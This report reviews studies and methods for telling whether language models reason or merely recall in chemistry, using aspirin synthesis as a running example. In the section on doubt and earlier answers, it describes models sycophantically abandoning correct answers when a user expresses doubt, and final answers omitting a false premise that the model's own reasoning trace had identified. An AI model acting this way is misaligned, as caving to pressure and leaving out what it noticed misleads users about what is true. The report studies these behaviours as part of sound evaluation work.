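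On reasoning questions whose answers change with the replaced details, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop on any one kind of question was 15.7 points, for the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions, which involve neither arithmetic nor dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, answered 95.67% of all the questions correctly on the real documents and 92.30% on the fictitious ones, a small drop in accuracy that raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%.

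Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models were answering from memory instead of reading. They counted how often a wrong answer about a fictitious document was the right answer for the real one. This happened in only 1.0 to 3.2% of the failures on reasoning questions, depending on the model. They concluded that direct recall of the stored answer isn't the main way memory affects the results.

That conclusion is reasonable for the errors they counted, but the test could miss recall. A fictitious document no longer mentions Apollo, so nothing in it would prompt a model that had been recalling facts about Apollo to give the old answer. The model would lose the advantage it had on the real document without ever repeating the real answer. A document in which only some details have changed is a better test. In the three models plotted in the paper's main text, accuracy fell as the share of replaced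 details rose to 50%, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the dip to conflict between stored knowledge and the text, which would mean that stored facts do get into the answers.

Failed reasoning steps don't account for the whole drop either. All nine models also did worse on questions that only required finding a changed detail in the document, six of them significantly. GPT-OSS-20B dropped 7.0 points on these questions, the same as on the reasoning questions. Much of the effect may come from models being worse at reading about unfamiliar things. So in chemistry, a lower score on P, Q and R isn't enough to show that a model's method depends on knowing the compounds. A tester should also ask something simple, such as the density of Q, to check that the model has read the question correctly.

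### Keeping the steps and changing the field

*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests models on 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in a pair should take the same three to five steps but need different scientific knowledge, so a model that solves only one of them presumably lacks a fact needed for the other.

The first question in one pair gives 2.0 mol of an ideal gas at 300 K in 49.2 L and asks for the pressure. The solver recalls *PV* = *nRT*, substitutes the values and gets 1.0 atm. The paired chemistry question asks for the pH of a 0.10 M weak acid with a dissociation constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver recalls that pH = −log√(*K*ₐ*C*), substitutes the values and gets 2.87. Both follow the pattern "recall a formula, substitute, compute", but the pH problem also needs a square root and a logarithm, so even this pair,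 chosen as an example, isn't a perfect match.

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to find out what a reasoning mode adds. They compared five reasoning configurations with five standard ones. In two of the comparisons both configurations were the same model with the mode switched on or off, and in the other three they were different models. A "gain" is a problem that the reasoning configuration gets right and the standard one gets wrong. Let *a* be the number of pairs with a gain on just one of the two problems, and *b* the number with a gain on both. The figure they report is the share of one-sided gains:

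$$\text{ratio} = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

In 63 of the 69 cases with gains (91.3%), only one problem in the pair improved. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that these gains come from better retrieval of facts. They argue that a better reasoning procedure would have helped with both problems, since both use the same procedure.

### Why the 91% figure is weak evidence

The ratio would be high even if the gains fell on problems at random, because gains are rare. Suppose a reasoning mode turned 5% of answers from wrong to right, independently within each pair. About 9.5% of pairs would have one gain and 0.25% would have two, so 97% of the pairs with any gain would have only one.

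In the paper's counts, switching on reasoning mode for Qwen3-32B, for example, produced gains on 14 original problems (12 + 2) and 7 partners (5 + 2). If gains on originals and partners were independent, the expected number of pairs with both would be 14 × 7 / 144 = 0.68. The last column of the table was calculated for this report and does not appear in the paper.

| Reasoning / standard | Original only | Partner only | Both | Both, if independent |
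|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, on / off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, on / off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | 6 | 1.92 |

If gains were independent, we would expect about 2 pairs in the "both" group, but there were 6. Gains therefore occurred together about three times as often as expected by chance, the opposite of what the headline suggests. This is only slight evidence of a shared improvement in reasoning, because four of the six pairs came from one comparison, and two problems may improve together just because they are about equally hard.

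Many of the gains may also be noise. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with the mode off, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. Answers that flip back and forth like this would rarely flip the same way on both members of a pair. The prompt also told every model to think step by step, even with reasoning mode off, so the comparison was between two ways of writing out the steps and didn't measure what a model gains over answering immediately.

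A real improvement in reasoning could also count as a gain in knowledge. If the standard model already solves one problem in a pair, only the other can improve. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoning gain on only the harder problem would raise their ratio. Errors in the answer key would have the same effect, and one of the example pairs they print contains such an error. Both problems in that pair ask for the probability that an average falls within a certain range, and both give 0.6247 as the answer. That is correct for the original, but the chemistry problem has different numbers and its answer is about 0.878, so a model that solved it correctly would get no credit.

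About 23% of calls didn't return a usable answer, mostly because the text hit the length limit. These failures were especially common for Qwen3-32B, which gave 88 unusable responses out of 288 in reasoning mode and 86 without it. Its accuracy rises from 37% to 54% when they are removed, so the main results must have counted them as wrong. Removing them barely changes the ratio, but the ratio would be high anyway, so this is little reassurance. Most of the models were small, and all were well behind the frontier of 2026.

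Abdaljalil and colleagues also stress that o3-mini, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA but lost to it by 24.7 points on IsoSci. They take this to mean that o3-mini reasons well and retrieves facts poorly. That is possible, but the two are different models and may have stored different facts. o3-mini also scored 65.1% on GPQA's graduate-level physics questions but only 43.6% on the much easier physics questions in MMLU-STEM. Missing facts are unlikely to explain a lower score on easier questions, so the marking program may have misread some of its answers.

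### Training a model to label its steps

A model's errors would be easier to diagnose if it marked which steps were recalled facts and which were inferences. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion weights to do this. For the training data, GPT-4o broke each question into steps and labelled each one "memory" or "reason". It turned the memory steps into factual questions, which a second GPT-4o call answered. A special token in front of every step showed its type.

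For the aspirin question with 1.0 mL of anhydride, a model trained this way should label "salicylic acid has a molar mass of 138.12 g/mol" as memory and "the anhydride runs out first" as reason. A chemist could then check the memory steps against a handbook and the reason steps by calculation.

Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.3% on three sets of general-knowledge questions after this training, and 73.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Jin and colleagues shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the steps, it still averaged 79.8%. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from correct labels, and perhaps came from learning to write out GPT-4o's steps. The labels were also more accurate for facts than for inferences. GPT-4o-mini classified 89 to 94% of the steps labelled "memory" as factual, but only 71 to 78% of those labelled "reason" as reasoning.

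Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the model's wrong answers by cause. It classified 98.3% of the errors on one set of questions as reasoning failures, and about 78% on each of the others. These shares depend heavily on how GPT-4o separated reasoning failures from missing facts. In the paper's example, the model is asked where a revolving door serves as a security measure. The answer is a bank, and the paper treats the mistake as a reasoning failure because the model's facts were accurate. But one could equally say the model lacked the fact that banks use revolving doors for security. Specialist chemistry also depends on rarer facts than these questions do, so missing facts may cause a larger share of errors there. The labels also describe the kind of sentence the model wrote, which may not reflect how it arrived at the content.

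### What reasoning mode adds

The best evidence that reasoning mode improves retrieval comes from Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*. They gave Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B simple factual questions, most of which need no chain of steps, with the mode on and off. They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is

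$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A fact that a model gives 2% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 10% for a fact it gives 0.1% of the time. Reasoning mode raised the result for every model at every number of attempts *k*, often by more when *k* was high. It therefore seems to help models produce facts that they would almost never give without it.

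*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) points out that a model could also do better over many attempts just by making more varied guesses. The paper considers two other explanations. The model might derive the answer from other stored facts, or it might get help recalling a stored answer. The paper argues that help with recall is the main effect. Gekhman and colleagues found support for this when they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of questions, single-attempt accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and about 28% with a normal trace, so the extra computation evidently helped even though the text was meaningless.

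The content of the trace matters as well. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning mode but succeeded after listing the kings in its trace. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning mode off. This recovered most of reasoning mode's gains over many attempts. False facts in a trace hurt accuracy, with 41.4% of answers right when every fact was correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because harder questions produce more false facts, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question.

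This kind of priming complicates tests that supply the missing facts. A prompt that lists the data for salicylic acid and acetic anhydride may help a model recall the published answer of 2.61 g, so a tester should supply the facts but change the question to one whose answer isn't online. A model may also have stored a fact that it fails to recall in reasoning mode. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can, and that further training improves their access to stored facts.

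Training models to write reasoning traces also seems to improve inference. On MemoReason's fictitious documents, where stored facts are of little use, OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 12.62 points higher on reasoning questions than OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long trace. The gain on the real documents was 15.00 points, so most of the benefit remained without familiar facts. More reasoning didn't always help, since GPT-OSS-20B gained 2.25 points on fictitious documents when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium, then lost 1.59 points at high effort. ChemIQ's results also suggest that reasoning training helps, because its questions need little recall and reasoning models did far better on them than models that answered directly.

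So studies have shown that reasoning improves both retrieval and inference, but the evidence for retrieval is cleaner. Gekhman and colleagues switched the mode on and off in the same models, while the OLMo and ChemIQ results compare models that also differ in their training. How much each contributes probably depends on the question. A tester can estimate this for a particular set of questions by asking them with reasoning mode on and off, each time with and without the necessary facts. These invented scores show one possible result:

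| | Reasoning mode off | Reasoning mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Facts not supplied | 40% | 60% |
| Facts supplied | 58% | 63% |

Here reasoning mode adds 20 points when the model has to recall the facts and 5 when it is given them, so most of the benefit comes from better recall. If the scores in the bottom row were 50% and 75%, the mode would still add 25 points when the model is given the facts, and most of the benefit would come from better inference. With the mode off, the prompt should ask for the answer alone, because the model may otherwise write out its steps anyway.

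## Asking follow-up questions about a procedure

A teacher who suspects that a student copied a lab report asks the student about it. A tester can examine a model in the same way on a procedure it has just given. The questions depend on the procedure, but five kinds cover most of what a teacher would ask:

- Why is this step there?
- What happens if someone skips or changes it?
- How would a failure show?
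- What could explain this odd result?
- If the answer is true, what else must be true?

### Three textbook questions about aspirin

Suppose a model has given the usual preparation of aspirin, in which 2.00 g of salicylic acid, 5.0 mL of acetic anhydride and five drops of sulfuric acid are heated in a boiling water bath for ten minutes, followed by water, ice and filtration. The maximum yield is 2.61 g.

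One follow-up question is why the procedure uses sulfuric acid. The acid is a catalyst, so it speeds up the reaction and is not used up. Its hydrogen ions attach to an oxygen atom of the anhydride, which makes the neighbouring carbon react more readily with the OH group of salicylic acid. Without a catalyst, much of the salicylic acid would probably still be unreacted after ten minutes. The reaction produces acetic acid and no water. A model that mistakenly says the sulfuric acid takes up water from the reaction has probably retrieved that explanation from pages about making esters from acetic acid, where water is a by-product.

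Why must the flask be dry? Water reacts with acetic anhydride to give acetic acid, which leaves less anhydride for the salicylic acid.

What does a purple colour with iron(III) chloride mean? It means that the product contains salicylic acid, either because some never reacted or because some of the aspirin has broken back down. Iron(III) chloride turns purple with many phenols, compounds that have an OH group directly on a benzene ring. Salicylic acid has such a group, but in aspirin an acetyl group has replaced the hydrogen of that OH.

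Answering all three questions correctly is only weak evidence that a model is reasoning, because the same questions appear in textbooks and lab manuals, sometimes on the same page as the procedure.

### Questions that depend on the model's own answer

To get past stored explanations, the tester can take the quantities the model chose and ask about something that follows from them.

| Kind of question | Textbook version | Version tied to the model's answer | Correct answer |
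|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a step | Why add sulfuric acid? | Would ten drops instead of five raise the maximum yield? | No |
| Changing a step | Why must the flask be dry? | How much water could the flask contain before the maximum fell below 2.61 g? | 0.69 mL |
| Signs of failure | What does a purple colour mean? | Could leftover salicylic acid explain a product that weighs 2.90 g? | No |
| Odd result | Why might the yield be low? | The dry product weighs 2.30 g and turns purple. Assuming no losses, how much of the salicylic acid reacted? | About half |
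| Consequences | What is the by-product? | How much acetic acid is there once water has destroyed the leftover anhydride? | 5.48 g |

The question about water is the most useful of these because the textbook rule, that moisture lowers the yield, is misleading here. The flask holds 52.9 mmol of anhydride, and the salicylic acid needs only 14.5 mmol. The other 38.4 mmol can react with 0.69 g of water before the maximum yield changes, so a few drops make no difference. An answer that only repeats the rule does not use the quantities in the model's own procedure. If that procedure had 1.0 mL of anhydride, 0.10 mL of water could cut the maximum from 1.91 g to 0.91 g.

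The two questions about the product's weight depend on salicylic acid being lighter than the aspirin it turns into. Complete conversion of the original 2.00 g would produce 2.61 g of aspirin. Unreacted salicylic acid can only make the product lighter than that, so a product of 2.90 g must contain something else, most likely water. A dry product of 2.30 g has gained 0.30 g of the possible 0.61 g, so about 49% of the salicylic acid has reacted.

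For the acetic acid, each molecule of anhydride carries two acetyl groups, and each group ends up in either aspirin or acetic acid:

$$n_{\text{acetic acid}} = 2\,n_{\text{anhydride}} - n_{\text{salicylic acid}} = 2(52.9) - 14.5 = 91.3 \text{ mmol}$$

The correct answer is 5.48 g, but it would be 6.75 g if the model's procedure had used 6.0 mL of anhydride, so the tester has to work it out after seeing the procedure.

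A model could recall a whole procedure and still answer follow-up questions about it by calculation, just as a chemist who has memorized a recipe can reason about it. Good answers show that the model can work with the procedure, but they are weak evidence about whether it recalled or derived the procedure. Bad answers are also ambiguous, since the model may have made an arithmetic mistake.

### Potemkin understanding: correct definitions, wrong uses

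A teacher can judge a student's understanding from a few questions because people tend to misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this may not work for models. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if a person could answer them all correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were facades.

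*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether an example fits a concept, produce an example within given constraints, and edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

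The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong, counting only the concepts it had defined correctly. Judging examples is a yes-or-no task, so guessing is right half the time. The researchers doubled the error rate on that task so that a score of 1 would match guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
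| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

Nearly all the definitions were correct, so counting only cases with a correct definition excludes very few. The potemkin rate is therefore close to the models' ordinary error rate on these tasks.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the study by Mancoridis and colleagues on three grounds: students also memorise definitions they can't apply, the study has no human baseline, and doubling the failure rates makes the results look worse. The post mistakenly halves the rates for producing and editing examples, though the study doubled only the rate for judging examples. The first two objections are stronger, because the study's argument depends on how people who can define a concept would do on the same tasks, and nobody tested people on them.

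The paper answers two related objections. The first is that one correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. The researchers therefore also required correct judgements of several examples, but the models' later performance was only modestly better. The second objection is that the tasks may be too hard for people. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but selected examples are a poor substitute for a human score. Some of the answer key is also debatable, because the psychology questions asked whether posts on Reddit, a discussion site, showed a particular bias, and counted the majority view of three psychologists as correct.

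A further experiment tested whether each model's answers were consistent, which required no answer key. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was one. The two answers conflicted in 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 1.5% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Flaws in the questions are unlikely to explain these inconsistencies, though a model can also be consistently wrong.

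For aspirin, the concept to test is the limiting reagent. After the model defines it, the tester can ask which reagent runs out first for given quantities, then ask for new quantities that make the anhydride run out first. The tester can also ask how far the 5.0 mL of anhydride in the model's own procedure would have to be reduced before the anhydride became limiting. The answer is to below 1.37 mL.

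### ChemInsight: scoring a chain of questions

A model can get a single follow-up right by luck or from memory, so answers to several linked questions are better evidence. *ChemInsight* has 203 questions in 50 bundles, mostly on organic chemistry and worth 262 points in all. The scope score is the share of points a model earns. In 23 of the bundles the questions build on one another and get harder, and these also earn depth points:

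$$S_{\text{depth}} = 2\,S_{\text{scope}}\,\sin^3\!\left(\frac{\pi\omega}{2}\right)$$

Here $S_{\text{scope}}$ is the number of points the model earned in the bundle, and *ω* is the share of the bundle it completed. If a model earns 3 points in a 6-point bundle, *ω* is 0.5. The sine of 45° is 0.707 and its cube is 0.354, so the model gets 2 × 3 × 0.354 = 2.1 depth points out of a possible 12. A model that half-finishes two such bundles gets 4.2 depth points, while a model that completes one and earns nothing in the other gets 12, although both earn 6 ordinary points.

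Gemini 3 Pro did best of ten models, with 27.8% for scope and 10.7% for depth. Human experts, who seem to be chemistry majors at top universities, scored 36.3% for scope. The depth scores look lower than they should because the paper divides depth points by 524, twice the points in all 50 bundles, although only 23 bundles can earn depth points. Even a perfect model would therefore score below 100% for depth.

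The depth score has added little information so far, since it mostly rises and falls with the scope score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same scope score (21.5% and 21.2%) but depth scores of 6.9% and 5.9%. The paper treats the difference in depth as meaningful, but one percentage point across 23 bundles could easily be noise.

The marking of "why" questions is also lenient in at least one case. One printed bundle includes questions about the products of two gold-catalysed reactions and about why a small change in the starting compound leads to such different products. An answer to the "why" question gets full marks if it covers any one of five key phrases, including "large tension" (ring strain). A model could therefore get full marks on that question by mentioning ring strain, a stock explanation in organic chemistry, even if it got both products wrong. The printed bundle also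 gives the same starting compound for both reactions, with a ring of three carbons, but the answer key for the second reaction requires a ring of four. If the test itself contains this mistake, correct reasoning would lead to an answer marked wrong.

All ten models date from 2025, so the comparison with human experts may no longer hold. Differences in how well the models handled answers in SMILES account for about 82% of the variation in their overall scores, so a low score may reflect trouble with the notation more than trouble following a chain of reasoning.

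### MolErr2Fix: finding and correcting mistakes

Another way to test a model is to have it find and correct the errors in a flawed answer. In *MolErr2Fix*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had language models describe 525 molecules, and chemists marked 1,193 errors in the descriptions. For each error, the chemists recorded its type, its location, why it was wrong and the correct text. A larger group of models, including three of those that had written the descriptions, then tried to do the same.

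| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the types of error present | 66.6 | Grok-3 |
| Mark the wrong passage | 60.1% | GPT-4o, with five examples in the prompt |
| Explain why the passage is wrong | 43.1% | o4-mini |
| Correct the passage | 12.5% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The first score is an F1 score, which combines the share of real errors the model reported with the share of its reports that were real errors. GPT-4o judged the explanations and corrections by comparing them with the chemists' versions.

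The four tasks are hard to compare, so the higher scores for noticing errors may not mean that models find this easier than explaining or correcting them. The average error passage is 420 characters long and the average description 652, so marking the whole description would give an overlap of about 64% with a typical error, and 50% counts as a success. Correcting an error often means rewriting most of the description, and the result has to match the chemists' version in meaning. Every description also contained at least one error, so the test doesn't measure how often models find fault with correct ones. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

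According to Wu and colleagues, the models rarely recognised that methyl salicylate, a compound closely related to aspirin, is an ester of salicylic acid. Another follow-up question is therefore whether methyl salicylate would turn purple with iron(III) chloride. It would, because its methyl group is on the acid group and the OH on the ring is still free.

### Planted errors in laboratory protocols

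Most tests of this kind on whole procedures come from biology. ProtocolQA, part of the 2024 test LAB-Bench, asked models multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols that each contained an error. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with 125 questions that have no answer options. A biologist changes one detail of a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The question describes the bad result, and the model has to name one error that would cause it. Across all types of task, models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench.

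A model that has memorized the original protocol could find the changed detail by comparison, without knowing why it matters. Some of the protocols in LABBench2 are unpublished, which makes this less likely. A tester can also add a harmless change alongside the harmful one. In the aspirin procedure, the harmful change could be adding 5 mL of water before the heating instead of after it, and the harmless one replacing sulfuric acid with phosphoric acid, which other lab sheets use. If the student ended up with hardly any aspirin, the water is the cause, because 5 mL is about 277 mmol, five times the amount needed to destroy all the anhydride. A model that blames the phosphoric acid is probably reacting to the difference from the version it knows.

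*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the laboratory software company Benchling, bases its 149 tasks on changes that scientists made to published protocols for their own experiments. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks, and eight other models earned 34.1 to 47.1%. The models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at judging which approach an expert would consider best. That sort of judgement is seldom written down, so a model would have little to recall. The models had web access, so it's unclear how much of their performance came from recall and how much from reasoning. The study has no human scores for comparison, and only one task concerned chemical synthesis.

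Both *K-Bench* (2026) and *LabOPBench* (2026) mention ChemReason-Bench, which tests reasoning about procedures in organic synthesis. *ChemDeduce* (2026) tests diagnosis more directly, asking models to identify 200 unknown chemicals by choosing tests in a simulated laboratory and interpreting the results. The models made plausible plans but had trouble choosing informative tests and revising their ideas as results came in.

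The purple aspirin is a small example of this task. If a sample turns purple in the iron(III) chloride test after a year on a shelf, repeating the test won't show whether the salicylic acid was left over from the reaction or formed later. Testing a fresh batch from the same procedure is more informative, because if it doesn't turn purple, the old sample probably broke down in storage.

### Doubt and earlier answers

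Follow-up questions can also influence the answers they are meant to test. Language models tend to go along with the person they are talking to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a tester replies "Are you sure?" to a correct answer of 2.61 g, the model may change it, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model had no good basis for the answer. If the first answer is wrong, the same question may prompt the model to switch to the right one simply because it implies doubt, which looks like reasoning.

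To measure this, the tester can express the same doubt after right and wrong answers and count the changes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After "Are you sure?", it drops 24 of its 80 right answers (30%) and corrects 8 of its 20 wrong ones (40%). These rates are close, so the model barely distinguishes the answers that need changing from those that don't, and its score falls from 80 to 64.

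A question can also put pressure on a model by assuming something false. Asked "Why does doubling the acid raise the maximum yield?", a model may explain the false claim instead of rejecting it. *RPCBench* (2026) tests models on requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of its 31,172 responses (21%), the reasoning trace identified a false premise that the final answer didn't mention. Recommendations are very different from chemistry, but the same omission could make a model appear to have missed a mistake that its trace identified. A neutral question would be "Does doubling the acid raise, lower or not change the maximum yield?" The set should include several questions to which the right answer is that nothing changes, so that a model can't do well by always finding a problem.

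A model's earlier answers also affect its later ones, because it predicts each new token from text that includes the conversation so far. Suppose it truncates 0.0145 mol to 0.014 mol and gives the aspirin yield as 2.52 g. If the tester then asks how much acetic acid forms as well, the model may answer 0.84 g, which follows from 0.014 mol, instead of 0.87 g. Teachers usually give credit for an error carried forward, and a tester should do the same by marking each follow-up against the model's earlier figures as well as the true ones. Agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that the model would give either figure independently, since it could have used the first to work out the second.

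The solution is to ask each follow-up in a fresh conversation, where the tester pastes in the procedure without saying who wrote it and asks one neutral question. The model can then use the quantities in the procedure, but it has no earlier explanation to stay consistent with and no sign that the tester doubts the answer. Asking the same questions in the original conversation too and comparing the answers shows how much the earlier answers affected the later ones.

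## Asking the same question in other words and notations

A tester can check whether a model's answer stays the same when a follow-up is asked in a fresh conversation, and also when the main question is put in other words or notation. A chemist who works out that 2.00 g of salicylic acid gives at most 2.61 g of aspirin will get the same figure if the acid is called "2-hydroxybenzoic acid" or written as `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O`, because all three refer to the same molecule. In *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) hold that a model that reasons about chemistry should reach the same conclusion in every equivalent notation it knows.

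A model should be expected to give the same answer to two versions of a question only if the versions are equivalent. `CC(N)C(=O)O` is alanine, an amino acid with two mirror-image forms, and the string doesn't specify which form is meant, while the name (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid does. Enzymes often act on one form and not the other, so a model could correctly give different answers to the two versions of a question about enzymes. A tester can catch such mismatches by using software to convert each version into a structure and comparing the structures.

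### Five checks

| Check | Example | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Same words, new conversation | The model's answers vary by chance |
| Reword it | "What is the largest mass of aspirin you could get from…?" | The answer depends on the phrasing |
| Swap the notation | 2-hydroxybenzoic acid for `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O` | The model reads one notation better, or stored the answer alongside it |
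| Reorder the atoms | `c1ccc(O)c(C(=O)O)c1` for `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O` | The model depends on a familiar string |
| Ask backwards | How much salicylic acid, with plenty of anhydride, gives at most 2.61 g of aspirin? (2.00 g) | The model may have stored the link in one direction only |

Repeating the question unchanged gives a baseline for the other versions. If a model answers 2.61 g in 18 of 20 repeats and in 17 of 20 rewordings, the rewording made no detectable difference. If it gives that answer in only 9 of 20 rewordings, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

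Reordering the atoms in a SMILES string is the cleanest of the notation checks because it changes neither the molecule nor the rules of SMILES. Software can write most molecules as many different strings, few of which will have appeared in any training text. Reordering lowered o3-mini's scores on ChemIQ's bond-counting questions.

### Asking backwards

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on invented statements of the form "A is B" could usually get from A to B but did no better than chance from B to A. They called this the reversal curse. GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. A likely cause is that models learn to predict later text from earlier text, so reading "A is B" mainly teaches them to produce B after A. The models could reverse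 a statement when it was in the prompt.

If a model correctly answers that 2.00 g of salicylic acid gives 2.61 g of aspirin but can't work back from 2.61 g to 2.00 g, it has probably stored the answer, since the calculation is equally easy in both directions. Getting both right is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a stored procedure for yields also works in both directions and some facts appear in textbooks in both orders.

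A model can also do worse in one direction for reasons unrelated to memory. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) introduced MolJSON, a notation that lists every atom and bond. GPT-5-mini converted 81.7% of molecules correctly into MolJSON from MOL V2000, an older file format that also lists atoms and bonds, but only 22.1% in the other direction. Converting into MolJSON mostly meant copying the lists. When converting back to MOL V2000, the model often misplaced a header line, and a more tolerant program for reading its output raised the score to 41.2%.

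### Measuring agreement

Raw consistency is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to both versions. Some of that agreement is luck, particularly with yes-or-no questions, so Yan and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = b_i] \qquad\qquad C_{\text{adj}} = C - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the answers to the two versions of question *i*, the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and *p*(*y*) is how often answer *y* occurs.

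Suppose a tester asks a model whether each of 100 compounds dissolves in water. The model answers yes for 80 of them when they are written as SMILES strings and for 80 when they are written as IUPAC names, and the two sets of answers match on 74 compounds, so raw consistency is 74%. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same mix would match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so adjusted consistency is only 6 points out of a possible 32. For questions with thousands of possible answers, such as "what is the product?", chance agreement is close to zero and the two measures are nearly equal.

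One of Yan and colleagues' results shows why the adjustment matters. They fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on the ClinTox data set to predict whether a drug had failed clinical trials because of toxicity. Its answers matched across notations for every drug, so its raw consistency was 100%, but its adjusted consistency was 14.1 points.

Even the adjusted score of 14.1 is probably too high. The model was 92.4% accurate with either notation. If 92.4% of the drugs had the same label, chance agreement would be 0.924² + 0.076² = 86%, almost exactly what Yan and colleagues subtracted. So the model may have given the most common label every time. A model that does this always agrees with itself, and its adjusted score should be zero. It would be zero if the chance term were calculated from the model's own answers. But Yan and colleagues subtracted the same amount for all three models they tested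 on ClinTox, so they must have calculated the term from the data set.

Free-text answers are harder to compare, because two explanations can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published a solution in *Nature* in 2024, called semantic entropy. The tester asks the same question several times, sorts the answers into groups by meaning (a second model can do this by judging whether each answer implies the other), and calculates

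$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a tester asks ten times why the flask must be dry. Seven answers are that water destroys the anhydride, two are that it dilutes the acid, and one is that it breaks down the aspirin. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if they all differed.

The tester can apply this to restated questions by comparing the entropy of the answers to each version with the entropy of all the answers pooled. If every answer to the SMILES version means one thing and every answer to the IUPAC version means another, each version has an entropy of 0, but the pooled value is 0.69. That pattern would mean the notation determines the answer. High entropy within each version would mean the model is guessing.

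### SMILES against IUPAC names

Yan and colleagues gave 300 chemical reactions to seven general models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus, and to one model tuned for chemistry. The prompt listed the starting materials as either SMILES strings or IUPAC names, and the model had to write the product. Adjusted consistency was between 0 and 1%.

The result is less damning than it sounds because the test left little room for agreement. Two wrong answers will rarely be the same molecule, so nearly all the agreement must come from reactions the model gets right both times. If a model gets 10% of reactions right when they are given as names and 4% when they are given as SMILES, its correct answers can agree on at most 4% of reactions, and would agree on 0.4% if the successes were independent. Low accuracy is still common on this kind of task. In *ChemDIRT*, Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026)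 report that GPT-5.6 Luna gave exactly the right product for 5.7% of reactions and Claude Sonnet 5 for 49.7%.

Yan and colleagues needed both answers in the same notation to compare them, so for one answer in every pair the model had to read one notation and write another. When they tested translation between notations separately, o3-mini got 0.3% of molecules right. A model that predicted the same product both times but couldn't write its name would have counted as inconsistent.

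Finally, the prompt told the models to output the product directly, so models without a reasoning mode had no space to work it out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could not reliably answer this type of question in both notations, but weak evidence about whether they were recalling their answers.

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the same molecules in both notations and penalized them for assigning different probabilities to the possible products depending on the notation. Consistency rose, but accuracy barely changed. Of the 300 test reactions, 46 went from having different answers in the two notations to having the same answer, and 6 went the other way. More than half of the 46 were complicated reactions such as oxidations and ring closures, where the models often went from two different wrong answers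 to the same wrong answer in both notations.

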